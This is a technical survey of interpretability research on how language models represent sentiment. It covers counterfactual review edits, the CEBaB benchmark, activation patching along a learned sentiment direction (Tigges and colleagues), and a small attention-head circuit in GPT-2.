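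To test how well the unedited words predict sentiment, the researchers deleted the edited passages from the training reviews, trained on the remaining text, and tested on complete original reviews. The SVM reached 57.8% accuracy and the LSTM 60.2%, although the remaining text is compatible with either label. BERT scored 49.2%, so it apparently learned nothing useful from that text. BERT's accuracy also fell far less than that of the other two models when they were tested on edited reviews instead of originals.

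Training on pairs also helped on other kinds of text. Kaushik and colleagues trained five types of classifier on either the combined data or the same number of original reviews, then tested them on Amazon reviews, Twitter posts and Yelp reviews. The combined data gave the better result in 14 of the 15 comparisons.

Even so, editing leaves traces that distinguish the edits from natural reviews. BERT learned to tell originals from edits with 77.3% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. Half of the edits in this collection are positive and half negative, so the traces should mostly cancel in a difference of means. They would not cancel if a researcher used only positive originals and their negative edits. In either case, a single whole-state patch copies the traces along with the sentiment.

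### Expert edits of the same reviews

Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, had researchers do the editing. They built contrast sets for ten datasets. Each set contains an original example and one or more edited versions, which typically have a different label. One dataset was IMDb, for which they used reviews that Kaushik and colleagues had already given to crowd workers. Three annotators spent about 70 hours on 588 reviews, 488 of them for testing. They tried to change as little as possible while keeping each review coherent and factually consistent.

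In one example, changing two phrases is enough to reverse the sentiment. The reviewer was "extremely tolerant" and felt "quite sick" by the end, and these become "extremely amused" and "quite happy". In another, a "rich" film becomes "low budgeted", which also changes what the review says about the production.

BERT classified 93.8% of the originals correctly but only 84.2% of the experts' edits. These edits seem to be harder for BERT than the crowd workers' edits, on which the version trained on 19,000 originals dropped from 93.2% to 88.3%. People classified the experts' edits almost as accurately as the originals. When the researchers tested one another on reviews that someone else had edited, they scored 94.3% on originals and 93.9% on edits.

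Gardner and colleagues also report consistency, the share of contrast sets on which a model gets every version right. BERT's consistency was 77.8%, about as low as its two accuracies allow. Its error rates, 6.2% on the originals and 15.8% on the edits, add up to 22.0%, so 78.0% of the pairs would be fully correct if no pair contained two errors. BERT therefore almost never mislabeled both versions, which means it gave both the same label in nearly all of the failed pairs. Such pairs are of little use for measuring how often a patch flips an answer, since the model already gives the same answer to both texts.

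Gardner and colleagues say that contrast sets have "solely negative predictive power". An error shows that the model gets the task wrong near that review, but a model that passes might still fail on an edit that nobody wrote. They also advise against consulting a model during editing, because that would bias the edits towards that model's mistakes.

### Changing one aspect of a restaurant review

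An editor who reverses a film review can change every reason the reviewer gives. In *CEBaB*, Abraham, D'Oosterlink and colleagues (2022) asked for narrower edits to measure how much each reason contributes to the verdict. They started with 2,299 restaurant reviews from the booking site OpenTable and asked crowd workers to change what a review said about the food, service, ambiance or noise. Each edit had to make that aspect positive, make it negative, or remove any opinion of it. The resulting collection has 15,089 texts, including the originals.

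The paper explains the scheme with a made-up review, "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter." The review is positive about food and ambiance, negative about service, and doesn't mention noise. Its overall rating is four stars. The rating drops to two stars if the lobster is described as "terrible" instead, and to three if the lobster is left out.

Five workers labelled each aspect as positive, negative or unknown, and five workers rated the whole text from one to five stars. A label or rating counted if at least three of the five agreed on it. 99% of the edits achieved their goal for the aspect, and 88% of the texts had an agreed star rating. The edits were often large. The distances between original and edited texts, measured in characters and divided by the length of the longer text, cluster around 0.28 and 0.77.

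An edit pair is two texts that come from the same original and differ in the label of a single aspect. The texts can still differ in other ways, even when their other labels match. One pair in the published sample is "We hated our afternoon at Shorebreak!" and "We loved our afternoon at Shorebreak!" The majority labels differ only for ambiance, which goes from negative to unknown, but neither text mentions ambiance, and the overall rating rises from one star to five. In another pair, an editor added a complaint about noise by changing "a HOTEL restaurant" to "an extremely loud restaurant", which removed the original complaint.

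The collection also shows how much ratings depend on the editor, because it includes two independent edits for 176 combinations of review and goal. Abraham and colleagues found that the overall ratings of the two edits usually differed by at most one star, and concluded that this variation has no major impact. That is reasonable for averages over hundreds of pairs. For a single pair, one star is a large difference, because changing the comments on noise from negative to positive raises the rating by only 0.72 stars on average.

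### From a pair of texts to the effect of a concept

Let $f(x)$ be the list of probabilities that a model gives to the five star ratings after reading review $x$. Let $u$ stand for a particular visit to a restaurant, and $x_u^{C=c}$ for the review of it in which aspect $C$ has value $c$. Abraham and colleagues define the individual causal concept effect of changing $c$ to $c'$ as

$$\text{ICaCE} = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x) \mid do(C=c',\, U=u)\bigr] - f\bigl(x_u^{C=c}\bigr).$$

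The $do$ means that someone sets the aspect to $c'$ and leaves the rest of the visit alone. Collecting reviews that happen to describe bad food would be different, because restaurants with bad food may also have bad service. The first term is an average over the reviews that the diner might have written after the altered visit. Nobody can observe those, so in practice the edit takes their place:

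$$\widehat{\text{ICaCE}} = f\bigl(x_u^{C=c'}\bigr) - f\bigl(x_u^{C=c}\bigr).$$

The average causal concept effect (CaCE) is the mean of these differences over all edit pairs with the same change. Both quantities are measured by editing the text and letting the model's internal states change as a result. They measure how strongly the answer depends on an aspect, but do not show where or how the model represents that aspect.

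The table shows how ratings change when an aspect goes from negative to positive, with people's star ratings for the same kinds of pairs as a comparison. BERT was trained on 1,755 texts, no two of them versions of the same review. Its figures use the most probable rating for each text.

| Aspect | Change in people's ratings, in stars | Change in BERT's ratings, in stars |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.84 | 1.90 |
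| Service | 0.98 | 1.42 |
| Ambiance | 0.93 | 1.27 |
| Noise | 0.72 | 0.75 |

BERT's responses to food and noise align well with the human raters', but its response to service is about 45% stronger than theirs. Abraham and colleagues consider the two sets of responses well aligned as a whole.

The main purpose of the collection is to test explanation methods, which try to predict such effects without seeing the edit. If $\mathcal{E}$ is the method's prediction, its error is

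$$\text{ICaCE-Error} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{D} \text{Dist}\Bigl(\widehat{\text{ICaCE}},\; \mathcal{E}\bigl(x_u^{C=c}, c'\bigr)\Bigr),$$

where $D$ is the set of edit pairs. The paper uses three distances. L2 is the ordinary distance between the two lists of numbers, cosine distance compares only their directions, and norm difference compares only their lengths.

Suppose a model gives the lobster review probabilities of (0, 0.05, 0.15, 0.60, 0.20) for one to five stars, and (0.20, 0.50, 0.20, 0.10, 0) after the review is edited to describe the lobster as terrible. The effect of the food is the second list minus the first, (0.20, 0.45, 0.05, -0.50, -0.20). If an explanation method predicts (0.10, 0.25, 0.05, -0.30, -0.10), the L2 distance is 0.32. The cosine distance is only 0.003, because the method is almost exactly right about which ratings gain probability and which lose it. But the prediction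 has a length of 0.42 and the true effect has a length of 0.73, so the norm difference is 0.31. This method would correctly identify the food as a reason for the low rating but understate how much it mattered.

### Explanation methods against a simple baseline

The baseline in *CEBaB* uses no theory of how the model works. To estimate how the model's output would change if the food were bad, it finds a different customer's review with bad food and the same labels for the other three aspects. It then subtracts the model's output for the original review from the model's output for the matched review. A separate classifier supplies the labels.

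CONEXP, a competing method, is almost as simple. It subtracts the model's average output on reviews with one value of the aspect from its average output on reviews with the other, and does not use the review in question. S-Learner fits a logistic regression that predicts the model's output from the four aspect labels, then changes one label.

The others use the model's internals. TCAV finds a direction that separates reviews with and without the concept, and measures how sensitive the output is to movement along it. ConceptSHAP divides the credit for an output among the concepts. CausaLM trains a new version of the model's representation that lacks one concept. INLP (iterative nullspace projection) trains a linear probe for the concept, removes from the state the information the probe uses, and repeats this until new probes can't detect the concept.

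The table gives errors for BERT with five star ratings, where lower is better. "Random" is the difference between two random lists of probabilities.

| Method | Cosine | L2 | Norm difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.67 |
| Matched review (baseline) | 0.61 | 0.81 | 0.44 |
| CONEXP | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| S-Learner | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.54 |
| TCAV | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| ConceptSHAP | 1.11 | 1.25 | 0.56 |
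| CausaLM | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.68 |
| INLP | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.73 |

No method is better than the baseline at estimating the size of an effect, but S-Learner clearly beats the baseline on L2. INLP matches the baseline on cosine, since the gap of 0.02 is within the variation between training runs. INLP's success depends on the model. With GPT-2 instead of BERT, its cosine error was 1.00, the same as random.

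Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't entirely fair. The baseline and S-Learner are given the change they have to predict and estimated labels for all four aspects, while the methods that use the model's internals are given neither. CausaLM and INLP can only estimate the effect of removing an opinion, so they can't estimate the effect of switching the food from good to bad. TCAV's formula also leaves out the new value, even though an improvement in the food and a decline call for opposite predictions. This may explain why its cosine error is no better than chance.

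The baseline's errors help us judge the third way of building pairs, which uses existing texts. A natural review that matches on all four aspects is a better stand-in for the edit than nothing, but its cosine error of 0.61 is still far from zero. Some of that error comes from wrong labels and from noise in the editors' work. The rest presumably comes from what the four labels leave out, such as how strongly the diner felt.

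### Causal Proxy Models

Wu, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations*, used pairs of original and rewritten reviews to train a second network, the proxy $P$, to explain the original model $N$. $P$ is trained to match $N$'s output on ordinary reviews. It is also trained to predict what $N$ would output if one aspect of a review were different, without seeing the rewritten review.

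In one version, $P$ receives the original review and an extra token that names the change, for example "food becomes negative". In the other, the researchers reserve part of $P$'s hidden state for each aspect. To represent a change to bad food, they run $P$ on some other review with bad food, copy the state reserved for food, and paste it into the run on the original review. Training then minimises

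$$\text{CE}\bigl(N(\tilde{x}),\; P_{H \leftarrow H_s}(x)\bigr),$$

where $x$ is the original review, $\tilde{x}$ the version with the change, $H$ the reserved state and $H_s$ its value on the other review. CE, the cross-entropy, grows as $P$'s probabilities move away from $N$'s. The operation is activation patching, but it now takes place during training. The pasted state is the only sign that the food has changed, so $P$ has to learn to keep its information about food there.

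Wu and colleagues tried two sources for $\tilde{x}$. Human edits gave them 19,684 training pairs, and matching existing reviews by their labels gave 74,574. They report the best results on CEBaB up to that time with either source, for both versions of the proxy. So a large number of matched reviews can be good enough to learn from, even though they are only a rough guide to the effect on any one review. This is useful for concepts that have no human edits.

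The proxy $P$ was also about as accurate as the original model $N$, and the researchers suggest using it as a replacement. Someone who keeps $N$ learns less from $P$, because training forced $P$ to store information about food in one place, which is no evidence that $N$ does the same. $P$ can be used to predict how $N$'s answers would change, but not to identify which of $N$'s states produce them.

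### Edits written by language models

In 2020, Gardner and colleagues advised against automatic edits that change the label, because producing them usually requires a model that can already do the task. This is less of an obstacle for sentiment, which language models now classify well. It is still a problem if the model under study writes its own test, because the model would classify edits that reflect its own errors as correct.

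Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) argued in *NeuroCounterfactuals* that minimal edits are too simple, and used a language model to make larger changes that still resemble the original. Training with these texts improved sentiment classifiers, in some settings more than training with human edits did. The added variety is useful in training data but a drawback in a patching experiment, because patching the whole state copies the extra changes too.

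Checking an edit is harder when the sentiment toward only one aspect should change. *Constraint-Aware Counterfactual Editing for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) tests whether each edit flips the label of the chosen aspect and preserves the labels of the others. An older technique, in which a model fills in blanked-out words, produced fluent sentences close to the originals but often failed to flip the chosen aspect's label. Fluency and similarity to the original are therefore weak evidence that an edit changed the sentiment as intended.

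Some edits produce text that doesn't make sense. *iFlip* (2026) gives an example in which a model had to change the topic of a technology news story about IBM's supercomputer. The model wrote that IBM, "the tennis giant", had created the world's fastest serve. The classifier still labeled the story as science and technology, and it's hard to call that label wrong.

Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) criticise CEBaB more fundamentally in *LIBERTy*. They point out that its reviews are short and simple, and that its four concepts have no complex relations among them. Their main objection is that an edit is only somebody's guess at what the diner would have written, so the effects used as CEBaB's correct answers are themselves approximations.

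They instead write down the process that generates the texts. For each of three tasks (detecting disease, screening job applications and predicting workplace violence), they specify a set of concepts and equations for how each concept depends on others. A language model turns the resulting values into a text, using a sample document and a description of the writer. To create a counterfactual, the researchers change one concept, recompute everything that depends on it, and have the language model write again with the same sample and writer description and no randomness.

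In *LIBERTy*, a change to one concept spreads to the concepts that depend on it, and the measured effect includes those consequences. A CEBaB edit instead isolates the direct effect of one aspect, because workers had to hold the other aspects constant.

The effects are exact only for the artificial process that Toker and colleagues specified, and they call their counterfactuals "silver" because the texts are synthetic. Even with the randomness removed, the language model can still reword unrelated sentences when its instructions change, and any such rewording becomes part of the measured effect. Across the five models they studied, the best explanations came from matching, the idea behind CEBaB's baseline, but using a fine-tuned model's internal states to find similar texts. These explanations still left substantial room for improvement.

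## A sentiment direction found from template reviews

Template reviews are the easiest contrast pairs to control, but they are the least like real reviews. In 2023, Tigges and colleagues learned a sentiment direction from templates and tested whether it also worked on phrases from real reviews. *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment* (Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2024) is a revised version of that work, published at BlackboxNLP, a workshop on interpreting language models. It covers more models and adds a test on long reviews.

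### The template and its words

Every prompt in their ToyMovieReview set has the same frame: "I thought this movie was ADJECTIVE, I VERBed it. Conclusion: This movie is". The adjective and the verb are either both positive, such as "incredible" and "enjoyed", or both negative, such as "horrible" and "hated". The prompt stops where the verdict should come. To score the verdict, the researchers compare five positive answer words with five negative ones:

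$$z = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5}\bigl[\text{logit}(t_i^{+}) - \text{logit}(t_i^{-})\bigr].$$

The positive answers are "great", "amazing", "awesome", "good" and "perfect". The negative ones are "terrible", "awful", "bad", "horrible" and "disgusting". With ten words, the score depends less on whether a model gives "great" a higher probability than "amazing".

Of the 85 adjectives, 55 are for training (31 positive, 24 negative) and 30 are for testing (16 positive, 14 negative). No method learns from the model's states at the eight verbs (five positive, three negative), so the verbs can be used to test whether a direction learned from adjectives carries over to another part of speech.

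All ten answer words are also training adjectives. When the adjective is "great", for example, a model can answer correctly by repeating it, without representing sentiment. This can't happen with the test adjectives, because none of them is an answer word. But a few of them have doubtful labels. "Modern" is labelled positive and "ancient" negative, though not everyone would judge films that way.

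### Five ways to find a direction

All five methods work on one layer at a time. Let $a_x$ be the residual stream state above the adjective in prompt $x$, and let $P$ and $N$ be the sets of positive and negative prompts. The simplest method is the difference of means,

$$\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{x \in P} a_x \;-\; \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{x \in N} a_x,$$

scaled to length one.

Logistic regression is a linear probe, used here without an offset. It fits weights $w$ so that $1/(1+e^{-w \cdot a_x})$ is close to 1 for positive prompts and close to 0 for negative ones. The direction is $w/\lVert w \rVert$.

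Two methods do not use the labels. 2-means clustering splits the states into two groups so that each state lies near the average of its own group, then takes the difference between the two averages. Principal component analysis (PCA) takes the direction along which the states vary most. Neither would find sentiment if the adjectives differed more in some other respect, such as how common they are. With both methods, a person has to check which end of the direction is positive.

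These four methods use only the states. Distributed alignment search (DAS) also uses the model's answers. It starts from some unit vector $\theta$ and patches along it, replacing the projection of one prompt's adjective with that of an adjective of the opposite sentiment. It then runs the rest of the model, measures the answer, and adjusts $\theta$ by gradient descent so that the next patch moves the answer further. The objective is to maximise

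$$M(\theta) = \sum_{x \in P}\bigl[\ell_\theta(x;+) - \ell_\theta(x;-)\bigr] + \sum_{x \in N}\bigl[\ell_\theta(x;-) - \ell_\theta(x;+)\bigr], \qquad \lVert\theta\rVert = 1.$$

Here $\ell_\theta(x;+)$ and $\ell_\theta(x;-)$ are the logits of the positive and negative answers in a patched run where $x$ supplies the projection and a prompt of the opposite sentiment supplies everything else. $M$ is large if the answer follows the projection. The paper's notation does not specify which of the two prompts $x$ is. If $x$ were the prompt that receives the patch, training would have to make $M$ small instead.

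The two-number model from the first section shows how DAS differs from the difference of means. Its states are (3, 1) for "great" and (-3, 2) for "terrible", and their difference, scaled to length one, is about (0.99, -0.16). The logit of "great" minus the logit of "terrible" is the dot product of the state with (1, -0.5), which gives the second coordinate more relative weight than the difference of means does. DAS would find about (0.95, -0.31), which makes the same angle with the difference of means as with (1, -0.5), because DAS takes into account both how much the texts differ along a direction and how strongly the answer depends on it.

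This makes DAS the only one of the five methods whose training optimises the quantity that patching tests measure, so one would expect it to do best on them. Researchers can also use DAS to learn two or three perpendicular directions, then swap the projections onto all of them at once.

### How similar the directions are

Tigges and colleagues compared directions using cosine similarity, which for unit vectors is the dot product. It is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The table lists the values for the first layer of GPT-2 small.

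| | DAS | 2-means | Logistic regression | Difference of means | PCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-means | 0.73 | | | | |
| Logistic regression | 0.87 | 0.79 | | | |
| Difference of means | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.99 | | |
| PCA | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.95 | |
| Random direction | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Logistic regression and the difference of means give almost the same direction. This is not very surprising, because with equal numbers of positive and negative words, a probe that starts from zero weights takes its first training step exactly along the difference of means. The agreement with PCA is more informative because PCA doesn't use the labels. The similarity of 0.95 means that sentiment is roughly the largest difference among these adjectives at this layer.

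Tigges and colleagues conclude that all five methods give noisy approximations of the same direction. The noise is considerable for the lowest cosine in the table, 0.73, which corresponds to an angle of 43 degrees. At that angle, only about half of one vector's squared length ($0.73^2 \approx 0.53$) lies along the other.

The revised version gives similar values for Pythia-2.8b, with a minimum of 0.70, but the methods agree less well on the newer models it adds. In Gemma-2B, the similarity between DAS and logistic regression is 0.51, and in StableLM-3B the similarity between DAS and 2-means is only 0.30. These values are still far above those for random directions, but the sentiment direction found in such a model depends quite a lot on the method used.

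All five methods also learned from the same adjectives. If the negative adjectives were rarer than the positive ones, every method could pick up word frequency along with sentiment, and the directions would agree just as well. Testing for this requires other texts.

### Scores for words on the web

OpenWebText is a large collection of web pages resembling GPT-2's training data. Tigges and colleagues projected its tokens onto the sentiment direction in the first layer of GPT-2 small. They divided the range of scores into 20 equal-width intervals and drew 20 tokens from each. GPT-4 then labelled each sampled token as positive, neutral or negative, given about 20 tokens of surrounding text.

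Tokens with very high scores were mostly positive and tokens with very low scores mostly negative, with a wide band of neutral words in between. To turn the scores into a classifier, the researchers counted a token as positive if its score was in the top 0.1% and negative if it was in the bottom 0.1%. GPT-4 agreed with the classifier 78% of the time when the direction was found with 2-means, 80% with the difference of means, 81% with PCA, 86% with DAS and 89% with logistic regression.

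The test covers only extreme scores, about one token in 500, so it provides little evidence about whether a slightly higher score means a slightly more positive word. The labels it treats as correct also come from another language model, and the researchers describe their check of those labels as cursory. The ranking of the methods is also unreliable. In the revised version, DAS drops from second place to last on the same model, with 80.8%, while the other methods score between 82.2% and 90.5%. That version lists the same five percentages for Pythia-2.8b, so one of the two sets is presumably a copying error.

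Another check tested whether a direction learned from adjectives would also sort adverbs by sentiment, using the template "The traveller [adverb] walked to their destination". In GPT-2 small, the 2-means direction sorted all the held-out adjectives correctly from the embedding through layer 9, and 92% of them at layers 10 and 11. On adverbs, it was no better than chance at the embedding, reached 84% after layer 6, and fell to about 60% at layers 10 and 11. At layer 12, it sorted only about a third of each correctly. In GPT-2 medium, accuracy on adverbs peaked at 95%, again near the middle layers. Accuracy varies a lot from layer to layer, so the exact peaks mean little, but it seems to take the model some layers to give different kinds of words comparable sentiment scores.

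### Sentences with a negation

Unlike these checks, negation separates the opinion a text expresses from the sentiment of its individual words. For example, "fail" is an unpleasant word, but "you never fail" is a compliment.

Tigges and colleagues wrote 27 short examples of this kind and followed the score of the negated word through GPT-2 small. In "You never fail. Don't doubt it. I don't like you", the scores of "fail" and "doubt" start negative and become positive after a few layers. The score of "like" starts positive and becomes negative, so the scores aren't all just drifting in the same direction. The table shows how often the score changed sign between the first layer and the tenth.

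| Method | Examples that changed sign | Median size of the flip |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 100% | 86% |
| DAS | 96% | 107% |
| 2-means | 96% | 69% |
| Difference of means | 89% | 45% |
| PCA | 78% | 44% |

The last column presumably gives the size of the new score relative to the old one, since a 44% change could not reverse a sign.

This is the best evidence in the paper that the score reflects more than the word itself, because the score for "fail" depends on the word alone in the early layers and on its sentence in the later ones. But the test has only 27 examples, and the published table doesn't compare them with the same words in sentences without a negation. The gap between PCA and logistic regression is only six examples. The experiment also doesn't cover harder cases, such as sarcasm or a verdict that depends on the whole review.

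### Patching on templates and on real phrases

All these checks read the direction without changing anything. For the causal test, Tigges and colleagues took prompts with test adjectives in Pythia-1.4b. One layer at a time, they replaced the projections onto the direction at the adjective and the verb with those from a prompt of the opposite sentiment.

Their score is the average change in logit difference, scaled so that 100% means the sign reverses and the size stays the same. If the logit for "great" is 2.5 higher than the logit for "terrible", a patch that makes it 2.5 lower scores 100%. The model's answer flips once the score for that example passes 50%.

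They then applied the directions, still trained only on templates, to the 460 pairs of phrases from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST). For these they used a different prompt, which gave the phrase as "Review Text" and ended in "Review Sentiment:", and compared the logits of "Positive" and "Negative". The table shows both measures on both sets of texts.

| Method | Templates: logit difference | Templates: flips | SST: logit difference | SST: flips |
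|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 109.8% | 100.0% | 47.0% | 53.5% |
| DAS, two dimensions | 110.4% | 95.5% | 42.8% | 49.0% |
| DAS, three dimensions | 110.2% | 95.5% | 35.9% | 39.4% |
| Difference of means | 73.9% | 81.8% | 27.5% | 17.4% |
| Logistic regression | 71.1% | 86.4% | 30.8% | 16.8% |
| 2-means | 67.2% | 72.7% | 22.1% | 14.8% |
| PCA | 62.7% | 72.7% | 17.8% | 12.3% |
| Random direction | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.6% |

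On templates, even the weakest method moves the answer more than halfway to its mirror image. DAS can overshoot, and does, because its training rewards a larger effect rather than an exact match to the other prompt's answer. The flip rates in this column are all multiples of 1/22, so the test set apparently had 22 prompts, and the gap between 100% and 95.5% is a single prompt. The order of the methods here therefore means little, except that DAS is ahead of the other four.

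The random direction is an easy control to beat. The states of Pythia-1.4b have about two thousand dimensions, so a random direction captures almost none of the difference between two prompts. Any direction along which the prompts differ noticeably would do better, even if it had nothing to do with sentiment. A harder control would be a direction that DAS learned for an unrelated difference between prompts or from shuffled sentiment labels.

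Each figure in the table also comes from the layer where that method did best. Using the test data to choose the best of about two dozen layers makes every result look a little better than it would on new data.

The SST results matter more because a direction that depended on the template's wording should do badly on phrases with different words, in a different prompt, with different answers. The DAS direction, learned from 55 adjectives, flipped about 246 of the 460 pairs. The drop from 100% is large, but even a perfect sentiment direction might not reach 100% on pairs matched this loosely.

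The gap between methods also depends on the measure. On SST, the average effect of DAS is 1.7 times that of the difference of means, yet DAS flips three times as many answers, because an answer counts as flipped only when the effect passes 50%. With an average effect of 47%, DAS moves about half the pairs past that threshold, while the difference of means, with an average of 27.5%, leaves most pairs short of it. The flip rate of 17.4% therefore understates the effect of the difference of means, which moves the answer by a fair amount on real phrases even though nobody tuned it on the model's answers. In some ways, this result is more persuasive than the higher DAS score.

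### Which SST phrases the test includes

Tigges and colleagues discarded the 17% of phrases that Pythia-1.4b classified incorrectly, then paired the rest. Otherwise, the model would have given both phrases in some pairs the same label, leaving no difference to flip. BERT similarly gave the same label to both versions of some reviews in the contrast sets of Gardner and colleagues.

The selection makes the results easier to interpret, but limits them to phrases that a fairly weak model classifies correctly. Many of those probably contain an obvious word such as "dull" or "charming", and a direction that mostly tracks such words will perform better on them than on the full collection. Some of the remaining phrases must also be lucky guesses, since the model has an even chance of being right when it can't distinguish positive from negative. Their logit differences would be small, so a modest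 intervention could reverse the sign.

In the revised version, Tigges and colleagues tested document-length reviews, a harder case, with ablation instead of patching. They used 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative IMDb reviews that Pythia-2.8b classified correctly, and removed the DAS direction at every token and layer. Accuracy fell from 100% to 57%, where guessing would give 50%. They ran the same kind of ablation on SST, including a version that removes the direction only at commas.

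The papers on the sentiment neuron report no such test. The result here suggests that Pythia-2.8b depends on its activations along the direction, but accuracy alone can't show how much sentiment information remains elsewhere. In the invented model, ablating the first coordinate also reduced accuracy to chance, although the second coordinate still separated the texts.

### Why more dimensions transferred worse

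If sentiment took up more than one dimension, DAS should work better with two dimensions than with one. On the templates, the second dimension makes no difference. On SST, the flip rate falls from 53.5% with one dimension to 49.0% with two and 39.4% with three.

Overfitting would explain this. One direction already reverses the answer on all the test templates, so any extra dimensions learned in training are likely to fit the particular adjectives and sentence frame. When the same subspace is patched between two SST phrases, the extra dimensions copy over any differences in topic or grammar that lie along them. Some of these differences push the answer the wrong way, and the rest move the model's state further from anything it would normally produce.

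A similar experiment on GPT-2 small used the movie adjectives for training and stories about characters' moods for validation. Adding dimensions improved the result on the adjectives but not on the stories. Tigges and colleagues take this as evidence that the sentiment feature shared across tasks is one-dimensional.

That may be right, but the training data limits what the experiment can find. The templates vary in little except how good or bad the adjective is. If ordinary reviews involved a second dimension of sentiment, such as the difference between a disappointed reviewer and an angry one, a method trained only on sentences like "I thought this movie was dreadful" would have little chance of learning it. The result shows that the templates contain one direction worth transferring, but not how many such directions exist in natural text.

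Directions learned from templates usually have their largest effect on SST near the middle of the network. A direction that came straight from the token embeddings would probably work best in the first layers. Tigges and colleagues speculate that the model forms its more abstract concepts in the middle layers.

### The authors' doubts

Tigges and colleagues worry that DAS in particular may overfit to one dataset, and that patching along the direction it learns may put the model in states that no text produces. They include the simpler methods partly as a check on this. More generally, they warn that using small datasets with many settings and several measures creates a constant risk of "gaming our own measures".

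They also doubt that they have found one universal sentiment direction. The direction they found could be only the largest part shared by several directions that different sentiment tasks use. They suspect that the feature would split into more specific ones on closer study, as other features have when researchers broke activations into more parts.

The models are another limitation, because they are small and old by today's standard. GPT-2 dates from 2019 and Pythia from early 2023, and neither family was trained to follow instructions, as current models are. The revised version adds some newer models, but to save computing time, the main patching table still uses Pythia-1.4b, which has 1.4 billion parameters.

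Du, Shi and colleagues (2026) use larger models to address the suspicion about finer features in *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models*. They studied versions of Llama, Mistral and Gemma with 7 or 8 billion parameters, all trained to follow instructions. GPT-4o wrote 3,536 short texts about 221 everyday events, such as a restaurant moving a reservation. Each event has a version with a good outcome and a version with a bad one, in each of four tones and for each of four audiences.

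For each pair, they subtracted the negative text's state from the positive text's state. They then added up these differences and scaled the sum to length one to get a shared sentiment direction, much like a difference of means. On events not used to fit the direction, the average difference pointed almost the same way, with a median cosine between 0.95 and 0.98.

Single pairs differ considerably from the average. The shared direction accounts for only 17% to 30% of the squared length of a typical difference, a cosine of 0.41 to 0.55. The rest varies from pair to pair and mostly cancels in the average. Part of this variation will be the wording of the particular event, but part is systematic. After removing the shared direction, Du and colleagues could still identify a pair's tone or audience more often than with shuffled labels. The difference between good and bad news is therefore not quite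 the same in a formal text as in a casual one.

It is less clear whether the model uses these finer differences to judge sentiment. Du and colleagues describe two experiments as interventions. In one, they remove the tone or audience component from already recorded differences and measure those differences again, so the model never runs with the component missing. In the other, they steer Llama towards a new tone while it writes, and 150 of 152 outputs keep the requested sentiment. Because they compute the steering vector by averaging a tone over positive and negative texts, this second experiment shows that one can change the tone without changing the sentiment, but it doesn't test whether the leftover part of a sentiment difference affects the model's verdict.

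### One direction or two

Tigges and colleagues also ask whether a model has a single bipolar direction, running from negative to positive, or separate directions for positive and negative. They answer that the question has no definite meaning, because each description can be rewritten as the other.

Suppose that the model has a direction $p$ for positive sentiment and a direction $n$ for negative sentiment. Define

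$$x = \frac{p+n}{2}, \qquad y = \frac{p-n}{2}.$$

Then $p = x + y$ and $n = x - y$. The vector $x$ is what positive and negative words have in common, which is that they carry some sentiment at all, while $y$ gives the sign. A text with an amount $\alpha$ of praise and an amount $\beta$ of complaint has the state

$$\alpha p + \beta n = (\alpha + \beta)\,x + (\alpha - \beta)\,y.$$

For example, let $p = (1, 1)$ and $n = (-1, 1)$, so that $x = (0, 1)$ and $y = (1, 0)$. A review with three units of praise and one of complaint has the state $3p + n = (2, 4)$. This equals $4x + 2y$, which represents a text with a lot of sentiment that is positive on balance.

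The experiments can't distinguish between the two descriptions either. The difference of means between purely positive and purely negative words is $p - n = 2y$, so the method returns $y$ under both descriptions. If $p$ and $n$ have the same length, then $x$ and $y$ are perpendicular, and a directional patch along $y$ turns $x - y$ into $x + y$. One researcher would describe this as reversing the sign of the sentiment, and another as replacing a negative feature with a positive one.

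The argument requires $x$ to be nonzero. Otherwise $n$ would be $-p$ and a single direction would be enough. Tigges and colleagues report finding a direction for words that carry either positive or negative sentiment. A score along $y$ alone therefore can't distinguish a review that praises the acting as much as it condemns the plot from a list of the cast. Both score zero, but the review has a large projection onto $x$ and the list has almost none.

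## How the model carries sentiment from words to its answer

In the template review, the model answers about a dozen tokens after the adjective. The sentiment score at "incredible" can affect that answer only if attention heads carry it forward, because the MLPs process each position separately. Tigges and colleagues traced these heads in GPT-2 small and found that some of the sentiment information passes through a neutral word.

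### Nine heads in GPT-2 small

The simplest mechanism would be a head at the final token, "is", that attends to the adjective and the verb (gives them large weights) and copies their sentiment to that token. To test this, Tigges and colleagues used path patching, which replaces only what one component passes to another and holds other routes fixed. Working backwards from the output, they first looked for heads whose direct contribution changed the logit difference by at least 5%, then for earlier heads that fed those heads.

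Lowering the threshold to include weaker heads gave a circuit of nine of the model's 144 heads. The table lists each head by its layer and its number within that layer, both counted from zero.

| Role | Heads | Main positions they read | Position they write to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary writers | 6.4, 7.1, 7.5 | Adjective and verb | Second "movie" |
| Summary readers | 8.5, 9.10 | Second "movie" | "is" |
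| Mixed reader | 9.2 | Adjective and second "movie" | "is" |
| Direct readers | 10.1, 10.4, 11.9 | Adjective and verb | "is" |

Besides the direct route, the model uses an indirect one. Heads in layers 6 and 7 write sentiment to the second "movie", the word just before "is", and heads in layers 8 and 9 read it from there. Tigges and colleagues call this the summarization motif, in which the model collects sentiment at a token that has none of its own and reads it later. The effect is modest in this short prompt. Patching the path from head 7.1 to heads 8.5 and 9.2 shifted the logit difference by 7%, and doing the same for head 7.5 shifted it by 4%.

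As a check, the researchers patched the whole circuit at the adjective and verb positions. Patching only along the sentiment direction flipped 58.3% of the answers and moved the logit difference by 54.8%. Patching along all directions flipped 97% and moved it by 75%, so the sentiment direction accounts for about three quarters of the shift. These percentages appear to use the same scale as the template patching results, on which an answer flips once the change passes 50%. The average effect of the sentiment direction is only slightly above that threshold, so many answers don't flip.

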